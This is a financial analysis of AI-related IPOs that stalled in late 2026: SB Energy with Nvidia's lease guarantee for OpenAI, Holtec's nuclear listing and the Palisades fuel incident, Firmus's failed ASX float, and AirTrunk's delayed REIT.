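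Nvidia's main interest is selling chips. Each generation of its systems at the first half of the Ohio site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to the company's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. In exchange for supporting the project, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of computing equipment there, with limited exceptions.

The November filing shows that Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of SB Energy shares, in two separate purchases of $1.5 billion each. Earlier reports differed on the amount. On 17 August NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment of $1.5 billion. According to 卜's summary, The New York Times then described this as a cut from the $3 billion that newspapers had mentioned earlier.

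One of Nvidia's two share purchases is a prepaid forward contract, which the companies signed on the day of the August announcement. Nvidia pays in advance and receives its shares later. The other is a private purchase of non-voting shares at the same time and price as the IPO, according to W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. 李 also mentions a 10% discount on one of the two purchases. The discount presumably applies to the forward contract, since the private purchase is at the full IPO price, and would give Nvidia about $1.67 billion of shares for its $1.5 billion. Postponing the IPO therefore delays Nvidia's $1.5 billion as well as whatever the public would have paid.

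### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Nvidia's largest commitment to SB Energy is a guarantee of up to $105 billion. In July the Wall Street Journal reported talks about roughly $250 billion for the whole site, but Nvidia's investors worried about the risk. The final guarantee covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts. It is still much larger than Nvidia's guarantees for other AI cloud companies' leases. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying those total at most $3.5 billion.

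This type of promise, called a residual value guarantee, is common in car leasing. The guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount and pays part or all of the difference if it is worth less. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains the Ohio version in detail, using a filing Nvidia made in August.

The guarantee takes effect for each building once SB Energy has finished it and OpenAI's lease has begun. Nvidia has to act only if OpenAI stops paying or defaults because it is insolvent. Nvidia can then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering certain costs. SB Energy must try to rent out the space at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and the guaranteed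 minimum value, up to a total of $105 billion for all the buildings.

Suppose a finished building has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion (the figures here are invented). If OpenAI defaulted and the best replacement lease were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. If the replacement lease were worth $10 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing.

OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any such payment. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that this promise gives Nvidia little protection, because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. It could still help if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage and later recovered. In an insolvency, Nvidia would compete with OpenAI's other creditors and probably get back only part of the money.

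The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI ends a lease on its agreed terms or earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI concludes that Nvidia is in effect lending OpenAI a credit rating until OpenAI has its own. Nvidia similarly argues that AI labs can have strong demand and fast-growing revenue but still lack the long credit history that lenders want.

Nvidia's guarantee lowers SB Energy's borrowing costs by reducing what a bank would lose if OpenAI, the tenant, defaulted. It does not make a default less likely. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so a bank relying on its credit alone would charge a high interest rate or refuse to lend. At the average rent across all of SB Energy's sites, the guaranteed half of the Ohio campus would bring in about $10 billion a year. On $80 billion of debt, each percentage point of interest costs $800 million a year, or about 8% of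 that rent.

The guarantee appears to give lenders substantial protection once the buildings are finished. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, which suggests a cost of about $84 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts under guarantee, less than the $105 billion limit. But the guarantee also covers certain power and transmission costs, and Nvidia says the guarantee does not support the full cost of the site. Nvidia's August filing left out the guaranteed minimum values of the individual buildings, so outsiders could not calculate how much of a loss the guarantee would cover.

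If OpenAI failed before a building was finished, Nvidia would owe nothing for it. SB Energy's shareholders would take the first losses, followed by the construction lenders. The same is true of the second half of the campus unless another guarantee is in place. Nvidia can choose to extend its support to that half, but if it declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor.

Shareholders have less protection than lenders even in the finished half, because money from a new tenant, a sale or Nvidia would normally go towards the debt first. Someone who bought shares at a high price could lose most of their investment even if every lender was repaid. The guarantee therefore makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow, but does much less to justify a $50 billion valuation.

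### Two views of the ties

The case for these arrangements rests on the project's size. No developer could sensibly build 8 gigawatts of data centres before finding a tenant, and few tenants would sign up without knowing that the developer could borrow. OpenAI's leases help SB Energy borrow, and Nvidia's guarantee makes the leases more credible to lenders. OpenAI also holds warrants, which give it a financial interest in SB Energy's success. If OpenAI left, Nvidia could help find a replacement, since it knows most of the companies that might want the space and would save money by filling it.

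Critics call the arrangement circular financing, meaning that companies fund the customers who then buy from them. Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". Zitron argues that the IPO is possible only because of such financing. Nvidia rejects the label, saying that OpenAI will pay the rent.

Both sides have a point. Nvidia's $3 billion share purchase is less than 2% of what SB Energy plans to spend, so Nvidia is not simply paying for its own sales through SB Energy. OpenAI's rent would have to come from its customers and investors. However, the lenders for the first half of the campus would be relying on Nvidia's credit, and the finished site would fill up with Nvidia's chips. On this basis, State of AI objects that Nvidia's answer addresses who pays the rent, when the issue is who makes the lease financeable.

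A more serious problem for buyers of the shares is that OpenAI, which is to rent 99.4% of SB Energy's contracted capacity, could run short of money. SB Energy would then lose its main source of future revenue. At the same time, SoftBank's investment in OpenAI would fall in value, leaving SoftBank less able to rescue SB Energy, and Nvidia would lose chip sales just as it had to start paying under the guarantee. SB Energy warns in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI".

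Buying SB Energy shares would be a very large bet on OpenAI. Samuel Kerr of Mergermarket, a financial news and data service, told Reuters that the shares let investors benefit from the industry's growth "without having to try and pick AI winners and losers", but that description would better fit a developer with many tenants.

The damage from an OpenAI default would depend partly on its cause. If OpenAI lost its customers to a competitor, the competitor would need more computing and might want a finished campus with its own power supply. Nvidia similarly argues that many kinds of customers could use its chips and take over the site. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, few companies would want 4 gigawatts in rural Ohio at anything near OpenAI's rent. State of AI considers the second situation more dangerous because the guarantee would cost the most when replacement tenants were scarce. Nobody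 has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size.

### How the IPO slipped

SoftBank had hired banks for the IPO by May, according to The Star's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* (2026). At the time, a company with little more than contracts had reason to expect investors to welcome it. Latitude Media reports that Fermi America, another Texas developer of power and data centres, had filed for its IPO in September 2025 with no revenue and no customers. The lack of a working data centre therefore did not by itself rule out a listing, although SB Energy was seeking a great deal of money.

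By mid-September the banks were struggling to find enough buyers in the price range that SB Energy and its advisers wanted. The company arranged a call in which two OpenAI executives, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Sachin Katti, the head of infrastructure, talked to investors about the prospects of the Ohio site. Some investors reportedly took the call itself as a sign that SB Energy knew about their doubts. News of the first delay followed a few days later.

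OpenAI's executives were a sensible choice of speakers because OpenAI's ability to pay is the biggest question about SB Energy's future revenue. But they could not establish whether SB Energy could build the site on time or what its shares were worth. OpenAI also stood to receive billions of dollars of SB Energy stock, so investors had reason to treat its executives' optimism with some caution.

When demand proved weak in September, SB Energy had not published a price range. Its roadshow was to follow once the SEC had finished its review, according to 황 (2026) in *SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, a Korean version of a Bloomberg report of 23 September. Investors therefore probably voiced their doubts in private talks with the banks, before placing any formal orders. The unfinished review may also account for part of the delay.

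The Information reported on 22 October, in an article summarised by 金融界, that banks valued SB Energy at about $60 billion and that investors objected because this rested entirely on expected future revenue. SB Energy's executives were waiting for Anthropic's IPO in November. A successful Anthropic listing would not make the Ohio rents start any sooner, but if those shares did well, SB Energy might go public in December rather than in 2027.

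SB Energy has more reason than Oura to accept a lower price eventually, because it needs money for construction. At the end of September it had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. It planned to repay some of its debt with a new credit facility, and SoftBank might also lend it money or buy more shares. Each of these would let SB Energy wait longer, but more borrowing would increase its interest payments, and selling more shares to SoftBank would leave a smaller part of the company for other investors.

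The 19 November filing is the clearest sign that SB Energy still intends to list. It contains accounts up to 30 September, which stay recent enough for a US IPO until about mid-February 2027. If the company and its investors can agree on a price, it can sell shares before then without preparing another set of accounts.

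## Holtec: how doubts about data centres reached a nuclear company

Unlike SB Energy, Holtec had an established, profitable business. It reported net income of $205.6 million on revenue of $269.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (Tracey, 2026). The company doesn't build data centres or rent out computing, but Kris Singh, who founded and runs it, blamed the market's view of data centres when Holtec postponed its IPO in September.

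### What Holtec does

Much of Holtec's established work is for reactors that other companies built. It makes casks for spent fuel, supplies heat exchangers and dismantles closed plants. Renaissance Capital (2026) calls these legacy services and lists three other lines of business: restarting closed plants, developing a small reactor, and related engineering and manufacturing.

The legacy services hardly depend on AI. A reactor produces spent fuel whether its electricity goes to a data centre or a steelworks, and a closed plant has to be dismantled whoever used its power.

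The restart business centres on Palisades, a plant of about 800 megawatts in Michigan that closed in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it, but in late 2023 began seeking permission to reopen it. The US Department of Energy finalised a $1.52 billion loan guarantee in September 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restored the plant's operating status in August 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Holtec has a contract to sell Palisades' power to the local grid from 2027, Asia Times reports. Weaker demand from data centres should therefore do the plant little harm at first, provided it reopens.

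Holtec's small reactor, the SMR-300, depends more on new demand. The company plans to build the first two, of 340 megawatts each, at Palisades. It submitted part of its construction permit application on New Year's Eve, according to Nuclear News' *Holtec submits partial construction permit application for SMRs at Palisades* (2026). By September, the NRC had allowed some early site work.

Singh expected Holtec to be building 10 to 20 small reactors at once in the next decade, at about $3 billion each, according to the Barron's article *Nuclear Power's Biggest IPO in Years Is on the Way*. Together they would cost $30 billion to $60 billion, and the IPO would have paid for less than a third of one reactor, so Holtec would need wealthy customers or partners. Singh said the company had been talking to data centre operators about buying nuclear power.

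Holtec said in its prospectus that it expected to benefit from a "surge" in demand for electricity from data centres and other new customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Camden's Holtec hopes to raise $750 million in an IPO* (2026). The risks it listed included a drop in the power that data centres and AI would need.

### The offering

Holtec aimed to raise $750 million to $900 million. In July, Renaissance Capital had thought it might seek $2 billion. Tracey puts the target valuation at about $10 billion, so the new shareholders would have owned roughly 9% of the company.

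If revenue in the second half of 2026 matched the first, a $10 billion valuation would be about 18.5 times annual sales, well above the 11 times that Oura wanted. It would be about 24 times annual profit, which looks less extreme, but an engineering company rarely keeps 76 cents of every dollar of sales as profit. Some of that profit probably came from other sources and may not recur.

As a rough guide, suppose Holtec's existing business was worth five times its sales, or $2.7 billion. Buyers would then have been paying the other $7.3 billion for a plant that had not restarted and reactors that had not been built. Much of the price probably depended on data centres, even though most of Holtec's present work has little to do with them.

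Shareholders would also have had almost no say in how Holtec spent their money. Singh's Class B shares carry ten votes each and would have given him 99% of the votes, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Tracey writes that this control worried some institutional investors.

Holtec had planned to complete the sale in the week of 14 September. Singh told the *Financial Times* on 16 September that the company had suspended it, according to an extract in nuclear-news' *Huge nuclear energy initial public offering put on hold amid economic concerns* (2026). Holtec formally announced the suspension on 17 September, citing "market conditions".

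Holtec and Singh gave slightly different reasons. In the interview, Singh described "a perfect storm" and blamed a sharp turn against the data centre economy in the previous few weeks. The company said it had consulted its banks and mentioned weaker confidence in new share offerings, including nuclear ones (Moltzen, 2026, *Holtec Postponed Its IPO*). The company's reason would also apply to Oura, while Singh's applies only to businesses that investors associate with data centres.

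### From data centres to the value of a reactor

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that nuclear power in the United States had lost ground to cheaper gas before data centres revived interest in it. When developers announce new data centres, utilities raise their forecasts of electricity demand. Higher demand suggests that a company selling power in ten years' time will get a better price. Investors use that expected price to estimate what a new reactor would earn and decide whether it is worth building. If they start to expect fewer data centres, the estimates of demand, prices and earnings all fall.

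A small drop in the expected power price can greatly reduce the value of an unbuilt reactor. Suppose a 340-megawatt reactor costs $3 billion to build, runs 90% of the time and costs $30 per megawatt-hour to operate. The operating figures and power prices in this example are invented. The reactor would produce about 2.7 million megawatt-hours a year. At $130 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about $268 million a year after running costs. For an investor who wants a return of 7% a year, 40 years of that income would be worth about $3.57 billion today, or $570 million more than the reactor costs.

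At a price of $115, the same 40 years of income are worth only $3.04 billion, and the gain shrinks to about $40 million. A 12% fall in the power price has removed more than nine-tenths of the gain from building the reactor, while the owner of a finished reactor would lose only 15% of its yearly income. The example leaves out taxes and the years of construction, both of which would make a new reactor less attractive.

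The US government wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining, according to Reuters (2026). This policy could keep some nuclear projects going even if AI companies needed less power than they expected.

Timing is a weakness in Singh's explanation. Most of the reactors Holtec hopes to build would open in the 2030s or later, so delaying a particular data centre from 2027 to 2029 should have little effect on their business. Either investors had come to doubt demand for power over the coming decades, or they were treating nuclear shares as another way to bet on AI and sold them when that bet looked worse. Singh's remark that investors view Holtec as connected to data centres, "rightly or wrongly", fits the second possibility better.

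### The fall in reactor shares

Shares in listed developers of small reactors fell steeply during Holtec's roadshow. Between 8 and 16 September, NuScale lost 25.8%, X-energy 23.9% and Oklo 17.8%, according to Prior (2026), in *Holtec Scraps $900M IPO*. Prior gives no source for the figures, but Tracey also describes heavy losses, with X-energy trading nearly 37% below its April debut and Standard Nuclear more than 20% below its July IPO price.

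The period Prior measured ended the day before Holtec's formal announcement, so the postponement is unlikely to have caused much of the fall. Some of the losses also predated the roadshow. If Prior's and Tracey's figures for X-energy refer to about the same day, then on 8 September its shares were already about 17% below their debut price. Funds that had bought at that price would have been losing money before Holtec asked them to invest in another nuclear company.

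Companies that own working data centres did much better. Shares in Equinix and Digital Realty, two large listed operators, had fallen only 1% to 2% in September when the New York Times reported SB Energy's delay, according to 卜. That fits the arithmetic above, since doubts about future construction should hurt operators with paying tenants less than companies whose value depends on that construction. It also fits Semafor's view that the trouble was worst far down the chain, although NuScale and Oklo would probably have fallen further than a property company in any weak market.

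A comparison of Oklo and NuScale gives Singh less support. Oklo offers its power directly to AI and data centre companies, while NuScale concentrates on utilities, as Prior notes. If doubts about data centres were driving the sales, Oklo should have fallen further than NuScale, but it fell less. Oklo may have taken some of its losses earlier. By 4 September PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, had dropped an Oklo project, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Round Up* (2026). With only two companies, the difference between their falls could also easily be chance.

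Reactor shares may have been too expensive. In *Holtec Is The Real Deal*, Bryce put the combined market value of eight listed US small-reactor companies at about $21 billion in the summer and described the sector as full of "froth and hype". One of them, Hadron Energy, had gone public with little more than a business plan. Bryce thought Holtec was the opposite, with 40 years in business and plenty of cash coming in. Investors who wanted to get out of nuclear power in September may not have cared how Holtec differed from the other companies.

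NuScale and Oklo both gained about 10% in the same week after unrelated news about small reactors, according to Prior. A gain of that size would have made up less than a third of NuScale's loss.

### The tilted fuel assembly at Palisades

Holtec also had its own problems. On 21 September, four days after postponing the IPO, it disclosed that a fuel assembly, one of the 204 bundles of fuel rods that the Palisades core holds, had tilted during loading. It tipped over after a machine had set it down and released it. It came to rest at a 30-degree angle against the far side of the core, according to *MI Nuclear Plant Seeks to Move Tilted Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026). The NRC confirmed that the rods were intact.

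The date of the accident is less certain than the date of the disclosure. Arney (2026) reports that the assembly tilted on 30 August in *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant*, a local radio report based partly on comments from a Holtec spokesman. Holtec (2026) announced that it had begun loading that morning. However, a company photograph in WCMU's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) shows workers loading the first eight assemblies on 31 August. Arney may therefore have given the date loading began instead of the date of the accident.

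| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August | Holtec begins loading fuel; Arney dates the tilt to this day |
| 31 August | The NRC issues a report on radiation protection at Palisades |
| 8 September | Holtec starts its roadshow |
| 17 September | Holtec announces the postponement |
| 21 September | Holtec discloses the tilted assembly |
| 25 September | Holtec withdraws its IPO filing |
| 30 September | Holtec asks the NRC for permission to retrieve the assembly |
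| By 22 October | Holtec retrieves it |

If Arney's date is right, the assembly was already leaning when Holtec began its roadshow. According to Moltzen, Holtec said that plant staff had notified the NRC and that the event did not meet the threshold for a safety report. As late as 17 September, World Nuclear News described the start of fuel loading as recent progress, without mentioning a problem.

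These reports do not connect the tilt to the postponement. Investors who did not know about the tilt could not have reduced their orders because of it, and the shares of other reactor companies were falling anyway. Even *Holtec’s Fiasco at Michigan's Palisades Nuke Demands Immediate Open Public Hearings* (Grossman and Wasserman, 2026), which opposes the restart and attacks Holtec on many grounds, does not claim that the tilt stopped the IPO. Holtec withdrew its filing after the disclosure, although it had said on 17 September that it intended to keep the filing in place, but the timing alone does not show why it changed its mind.

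Investors already had other reasons to worry about Palisades. Holtec had planned to restart the plant at the end of 2025, but maintenance problems, including thousands of cracked steam generator tubes, delayed the restart, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading begins at Palisades nuclear plant* (2026). Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026) reported that Holtec then missed a February 2026 target and by July was no longer giving a date. Holtec also disclosed in its 8 September filing that its Palisades backlog had shrunk since December.

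The NRC's report of 31 August added two violations of radiation protection rules. In February, workers entered a pit before anyone had surveyed its floor. A technician later measured contamination on the floor at 13 times the level at which work should have stopped. The NRC put both violations in its least serious category and found no sign that workers had come close to their dose limits, Moltzen reports.

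These problems gave buyers good reason to offer less for Holtec than Singh wanted, but they do not explain why NuScale and X-energy lost about a quarter of their value in just over a week. The general fall in reactor shares therefore better explains the timing of the postponement, though Palisades and Singh's voting control may have made Holtec harder to sell once that fall had begun.

To retrieve the fuel assembly, Holtec designed and built a lifting device in two weeks, and the NRC had to make a one-time change to the plant's licensing terms, according to World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026). Holtec still had to finish loading the fuel and test the plant before restarting it. The NRC had also recently warned the company about a "chilled work environment", according to Combs (2026), in *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics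 of restart escalate concerns*. The term refers to a workplace where staff are reluctant to raise safety concerns. In a future IPO, Holtec would have to persuade investors that it can run a reactor in addition to servicing other companies' plants.

### Opposition to data centres

Politics may have contributed to the turn against data centres that Singh described. Opposition had been growing for months, especially in rural areas, where residents objected to data centres' use of water and electricity and their effect on air quality. Investors were beginning to take the opposition into account, according to the New York Times report that 卜 summarises.

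卜 gives examples from three states. Ohio, where SB Energy plans its largest site, was becoming a centre of the dispute. In New Mexico, Deb Haaland, a former US interior secretary running for governor, promised to pause all new data centre projects if she won, and wanted developers to invest heavily in renewable energy. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had recently ordered a pause on new data centre construction. 卜 does not give the length of the pause or any exceptions, so its practical effect is unclear. SB Energy's November filing still described both of its Texas sites as under construction, which suggests that the pause did not stop work already in progress.

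The clearest link between opposition and financing is in New Mexico, where Oracle is developing a 4.5-gigawatt campus called Project Jupiter to supply computing to OpenAI. Residents objected to its effects on water and air, and the state land office refused to approve a gas pipeline. 卜 lists the objections and the refusal among the reasons the project's loans were trading below face value. Lenders can price in the risk that a developer unable to get gas to its power plant will have to find another source of electricity or open late.

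卜's account includes no reply from the developers. Those with permits could argue that a pause on new projects makes their sites more valuable, because tenants would have fewer sites to choose from. The small losses at Equinix and Digital Realty are consistent with that. The argument is weaker for SB Energy, because its Ohio campus still depended on a gas plant that lacked some of its permits.

The effect of a state ban on Holtec depends on how far the opposition spreads. If Texas turned data centres away and developers built them in Michigan instead, total demand for power would change little, and Holtec might gain customers near Palisades. If many states followed Texas, national demand for power would grow more slowly, and so would the need for new reactors. Holtec could also face local opposition to its reactors. Some residents near Palisades have already tried to stop the restart, arguing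 that the plant was outdated and unreliable even before it closed.

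## Private valuations and public buyers: Firmus, AirTrunk and Elice

Oura, SB Energy and Holtec all planned to list in the United States. In October, three companies had trouble with planned listings elsewhere: Firmus in Australia, AirTrunk in Singapore, and Elice, an AI cloud company, in South Korea. *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026), from the Australian market site The Bull, blames Firmus's failed listing on a gap between private valuations and what public markets would pay. That explanation fits Firmus only partly and AirTrunk poorly.

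### How a private round sets a valuation

A private company usually raises money from a handful of funds. One fund negotiates the share price with the company, and the others pay the same price. In April 2026 Firmus raised $505 million at a valuation of $5.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $505M at $5.5B valuation ahead of ASX IPO* (2026). The new investors bought about 9% of the company, and their price also set the value of the other 91%, which nobody had just bought.

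Selling shares privately tends to produce high prices, because the company looks for the investors who value it most. A fund that thinks the shares are worth half as much stays away, so its opinion doesn't affect the valuation. In a public market, that fund can act on its opinion by selling any shares it owns or by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers were already watching Firmus before its planned listing, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds circle Firmus as $7bn IPO creates potential short opportunity*.

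Some private investors also gain in ways that a public fund does not. Firmus raised another $2 billion in August from Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone and Jane Street (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*). Firmus buys Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from Firmus's growth even if its shares in the company do badly.

Private investors also often receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. A common one is the liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold cheaply or closes down, preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything.

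A hypothetical example shows how a liquidation preference can inflate a valuation. A fund pays $100 million for 10% of a company, which implies a valuation of $1 billion. The company will be worth either $1.5 billion or $50 million, with equal chances. If it is worth $1.5 billion, the fund's stake is worth $150 million. If it is worth $50 million, the fund takes all of it because the fund is paid first. The stake is therefore worth $100 million on average, so the fund has paid a fair price, but the company is worth only $775 million on average. An IPO normally converts preferred shares into ordinary ones, so a public buyer would have good reason to value the company at over a fifth less than the $1 billion implied by the private round.

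Some Firmus investors also had protection against a delay. According to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026), an article on the financial site Second Order, they were to receive bonus shares if the company had not listed by 30 November. Firmus withdrew its IPO in October, so it had little chance of meeting that deadline.

Private valuations are not always too high. Funds in a private round are risking money, and they can often study a company's contracts and forecasts for weeks. A fund buying shares in an IPO may have only a prospectus and an hour with the managers.

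### What Firmus was worth and what it had built

Firmus started in 2019 as a bitcoin mining company and now sells computing to customers including Meta and OpenAI. Sean reports that it lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million in the year to June 2026.

Firmus's valuation rose much faster than its business. 虎嗅网 puts it at A$1.85 billion in September 2025 and about A$15 billion after the August 2026 round. The table converts the private rounds at October's exchange rate of about 70 US cents to the Australian dollar.

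| Date | Event | Valuation | Money raised or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Private valuation | A$1.85 billion | |
| April 2026 | Private round | A$7.9 billion | A$0.7 billion |
| August 2026 | Private round | A$15 billion | A$2.9 billion |
| October 2026 | IPO at A$11 a share | A$44 billion | A$7 billion |
| October 2026 | IPO at A$8.25 a share | A$33 billion | A$5.25 billion, if the number of shares stayed the same |

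Firmus's IPO valuation was almost 24 times its valuation a year earlier and nearly three times its August valuation. On 14 September, *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026) still gave the August figure of above $10.5 billion, or about A$15 billion, so the company may not have settled on a price by then.

A valuation of A$44 billion, or about US$30 billion, would have been around 600 times Firmus's revenue for the past year. As with SB Energy, the multiple was so high mainly because little of the business existed yet. Firmus was running about a twentieth of the capacity it intended to build. 虎嗅网 cites a Breakingviews figure of 42 megawatts in operation, all at the Melbourne site, against a target of one gigawatt. Sean counts 46 megawatts by including a smaller site in Singapore, and another 865 in projects that Firmus is building or planning in Tasmania, Malaysia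 and Indonesia.

The Melbourne site is operating. Epoch AI, a research group that uses satellite images and company disclosures, estimates in *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) that the site supplies 41 megawatts to its computers and cost about $1.6 billion. That cost is roughly 5% of the valuation Firmus wanted, so nearly all the rest had to come from future sites.

Customers had signed up for some of that future capacity, but it is unclear how much. The directors' letter in the annual accounts put future contracts with large technology companies at $19.4 billion, while the offer document gave $72.8 billion, according to Sean. Firmus may have signed more contracts after the end of its financial year, or the two figures may cover different things. If the company did add $50 billion of contracts, a higher valuation than in August was reasonable, but whether it should have been three times as high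 depends on what those contracts would cost to fulfil.

### Why the IPO failed

By Thursday 8 October the lead banks were struggling to find buyers at A$11 a share and tried to save the sale by cutting the price by a quarter, to about A$8.25. The Australian and The Australian Financial Review reported this from anonymous sources, according to *Hero to zero* (2026), a report by the Australian news agency AAP. On Friday Firmus withdrew its application to list. The IPO would have been the second-largest in Australian history.

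Firmus cited market volatility. Its board said that the available terms "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the Company's business" or its long-term prospects, and that the company would look for private capital. In effect, the board was saying that the price was too low. Rob Talevski, head of the broker Webull's Australian arm, told AAP more bluntly that the demand was "not there".

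Even after the cut, Firmus was asking public investors to pay A$8.25 a share, more than twice what Nvidia and the other funds had paid two months earlier, in August. The failed sale therefore shows that public buyers rejected a large increase on the private price, but they might have accepted the private price itself.

Jun Bei Liu of the fund manager Ten Cap said publicly that the company's valuation should be below A$10 billion, a third less than in August, 杨 reports in *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. 杨 describes Australian fund managers as generally sceptical but gives no figures from the others.

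Estimates varied so widely partly because Firmus planned to borrow heavily. Lochlan Holloway, a strategist at the research firm Morningstar, said its debt could reach US$30 billion once it had built everything, according to 虎嗅网. That would be about six times the operating earnings the company forecast for 2028, which implies earnings of about US$5 billion. At A$11 a share, the shares and this future debt together come to about US$60 billion, or 12 times those earnings. At Liu's limit of A$10 billion, they come to about US$37 billion, or a little over seven times.

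Both multiples are within the range investors might pay for a growing company, yet one makes the shares worth more than four times as much as the other. The debt also magnifies the effect of a shortfall in earnings. Suppose Firmus earns 20% less than its forecast in 2028 and investors still value it at 12 times earnings. The company's total value falls from US$60 billion to US$48 billion, but it still owes US$30 billion, so the value left for shareholders falls 40%, from US$30 billion to US$18 billion. This calculation is rough because it combines a share price from 2026 with debt from later years, but it shows why a buyer with a fairly small doubt about the forecast might want a large discount.

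Firmus's supporters preferred forward-looking measures. 杨 mentions an unusual one, "EV+1/EBIT+2", which appears to divide the company's value one year ahead, including debt, by its operating profit two years ahead. Such measures are understandable for a company whose sites are unfinished, but they leave out the chance that the sites open late, and some of its Tasmanian projects had already met local opposition.

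Maas Group, a listed Australian industrial company, supplies Firmus and owns 3.2% of it. Its shares fell more than 20% on the Thursday, and the company attributed the fall to speculation about the IPO, AAP reported. Maas's stake would have been worth about A$1.4 billion at the IPO price, compared with about A$480 million at the August valuation. Investors in Maas had evidently been counting on some of that gain, though they may also have worried about lost orders.

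At the end of October, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) was making early inquiries into whether brokers had misrepresented the Firmus listing or had conflicts of interest, according to AAP's *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026). ASIC had not opened an official investigation, according to iTnews' *ASIC talking to bankers over failed Firmus IPO*, and nobody had shown that the brokers did anything wrong.

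Firmus still needed money after it withdrew. It had committed to buy $8.3 billion of chips for its site in Batam, Indonesia, with up to $550 million of prepayments due by December. The $2 billion it raised in August presumably helped, but the prepayments alone were more than ten times the past year's revenue. In mid-November the company was still looking for private money, Sean writes. A new private round would be the best test of The Bull's explanation. If funds again valued Firmus at A$15 billion or more, after public investors had refused to, that would show that the two groups value the company differently. A much lower valuation would suggest that the August price had been too high.

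### AirTrunk and the yield on a property trust

AirTrunk was much more established than Firmus. It operates in Australia, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and customers had committed to more than 800 megawatts of its capacity. Blackstone and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments bought it in 2024 for A$24 billion, which 杨 calls the largest data centre deal on record at the time. AirTrunk still postponed a listing that would have raised only about US$1.5 billion.

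AirTrunk wanted to list a real estate investment trust (REIT), which owns buildings, collects the rent and pays most of its income to investors. In Singapore, REITs normally pay out at least 90% of their taxable income in exchange for favourable tax treatment. This leaves them little money for growth, so buyers value them mostly for the regular payments. The key figure is the yield, which is the yearly payment divided by the price.

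AirTrunk first planned to offer a yield of 5.5%, then considered about 6%, according to 金融界's *AirTrunk推迟新加坡15亿美元REIT IPO至明年* (2026). If the annual payment stays the same, a higher yield means a lower price. A unit that pays $5.50 a year yields 5.5% at $100 and 6% at about $91.70.

Even that yield was not very attractive in October, when a ten-year US government bond yielded 5.22%. 杨 calculates that the trust would have paid only 0.78 percentage points more, and its buyers would have taken on the risks of a single industry, a few large tenants and changes in exchange rates. A buyer who wanted two percentage points more than the bond would have paid only about $76 for the unit in the example. However, rents can rise while a bond's payments stay the same, and an investor in Singapore may compare the trust with local bonds instead of American ones.

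Private valuation is a weak explanation in AirTrunk's case. Blackstone and its partner bought the whole company, so their price did not come from a few funds buying a small stake with special protections. The trust's buyers also did not have to believe that earnings would grow a hundredfold. They mainly had to decide how much extra income they wanted for holding data centres instead of bonds, and rising interest rates had changed that amount. 杨 similarly concludes that valuation stopped Firmus's listing and interest rates stopped AirTrunk's.

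Blackstone may still have been unwilling to accept a lower price. The trust was expected to be valued at about US$15 billion, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk delays Singapore Reit IPO amid AI stock sell-off, sources say* (2026), so an IPO of US$1.5 billion would have sold about a tenth of it. If that valuation assumed a yield of 5.5%, raising the yield to 6% would have reduced it by US$1.25 billion, nearly as much as the IPO was to raise. Most of that loss would have fallen on the units not sold in the IPO. To that extent AirTrunk resembles Oura, whose owners could also wait.

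The Business Times headline on a Reuters report links the delay to a fall in AI shares. Asian share prices reached a two-month low on 13 October, led by chipmakers. AirTrunk had intended to start its roadshow in early October and had already put the plan on hold by then, so that day's fall cannot have caused the delay. Falls earlier in the month may have contributed. The sources in 金融界 mentioned both market volatility and interest rates.

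A second property trust's delay supports the interest-rate explanation. Vitro, the data centre business of the Philippine telecoms company PLDT, postponed its REIT listing to 2027 at about the same time, citing rising rates as one reason, 杨 reports. Since Vitro also owns data centres, doubts about the industry may also have contributed to its delay. A postponed listing by a trust that owns offices or shopping centres would be better evidence.

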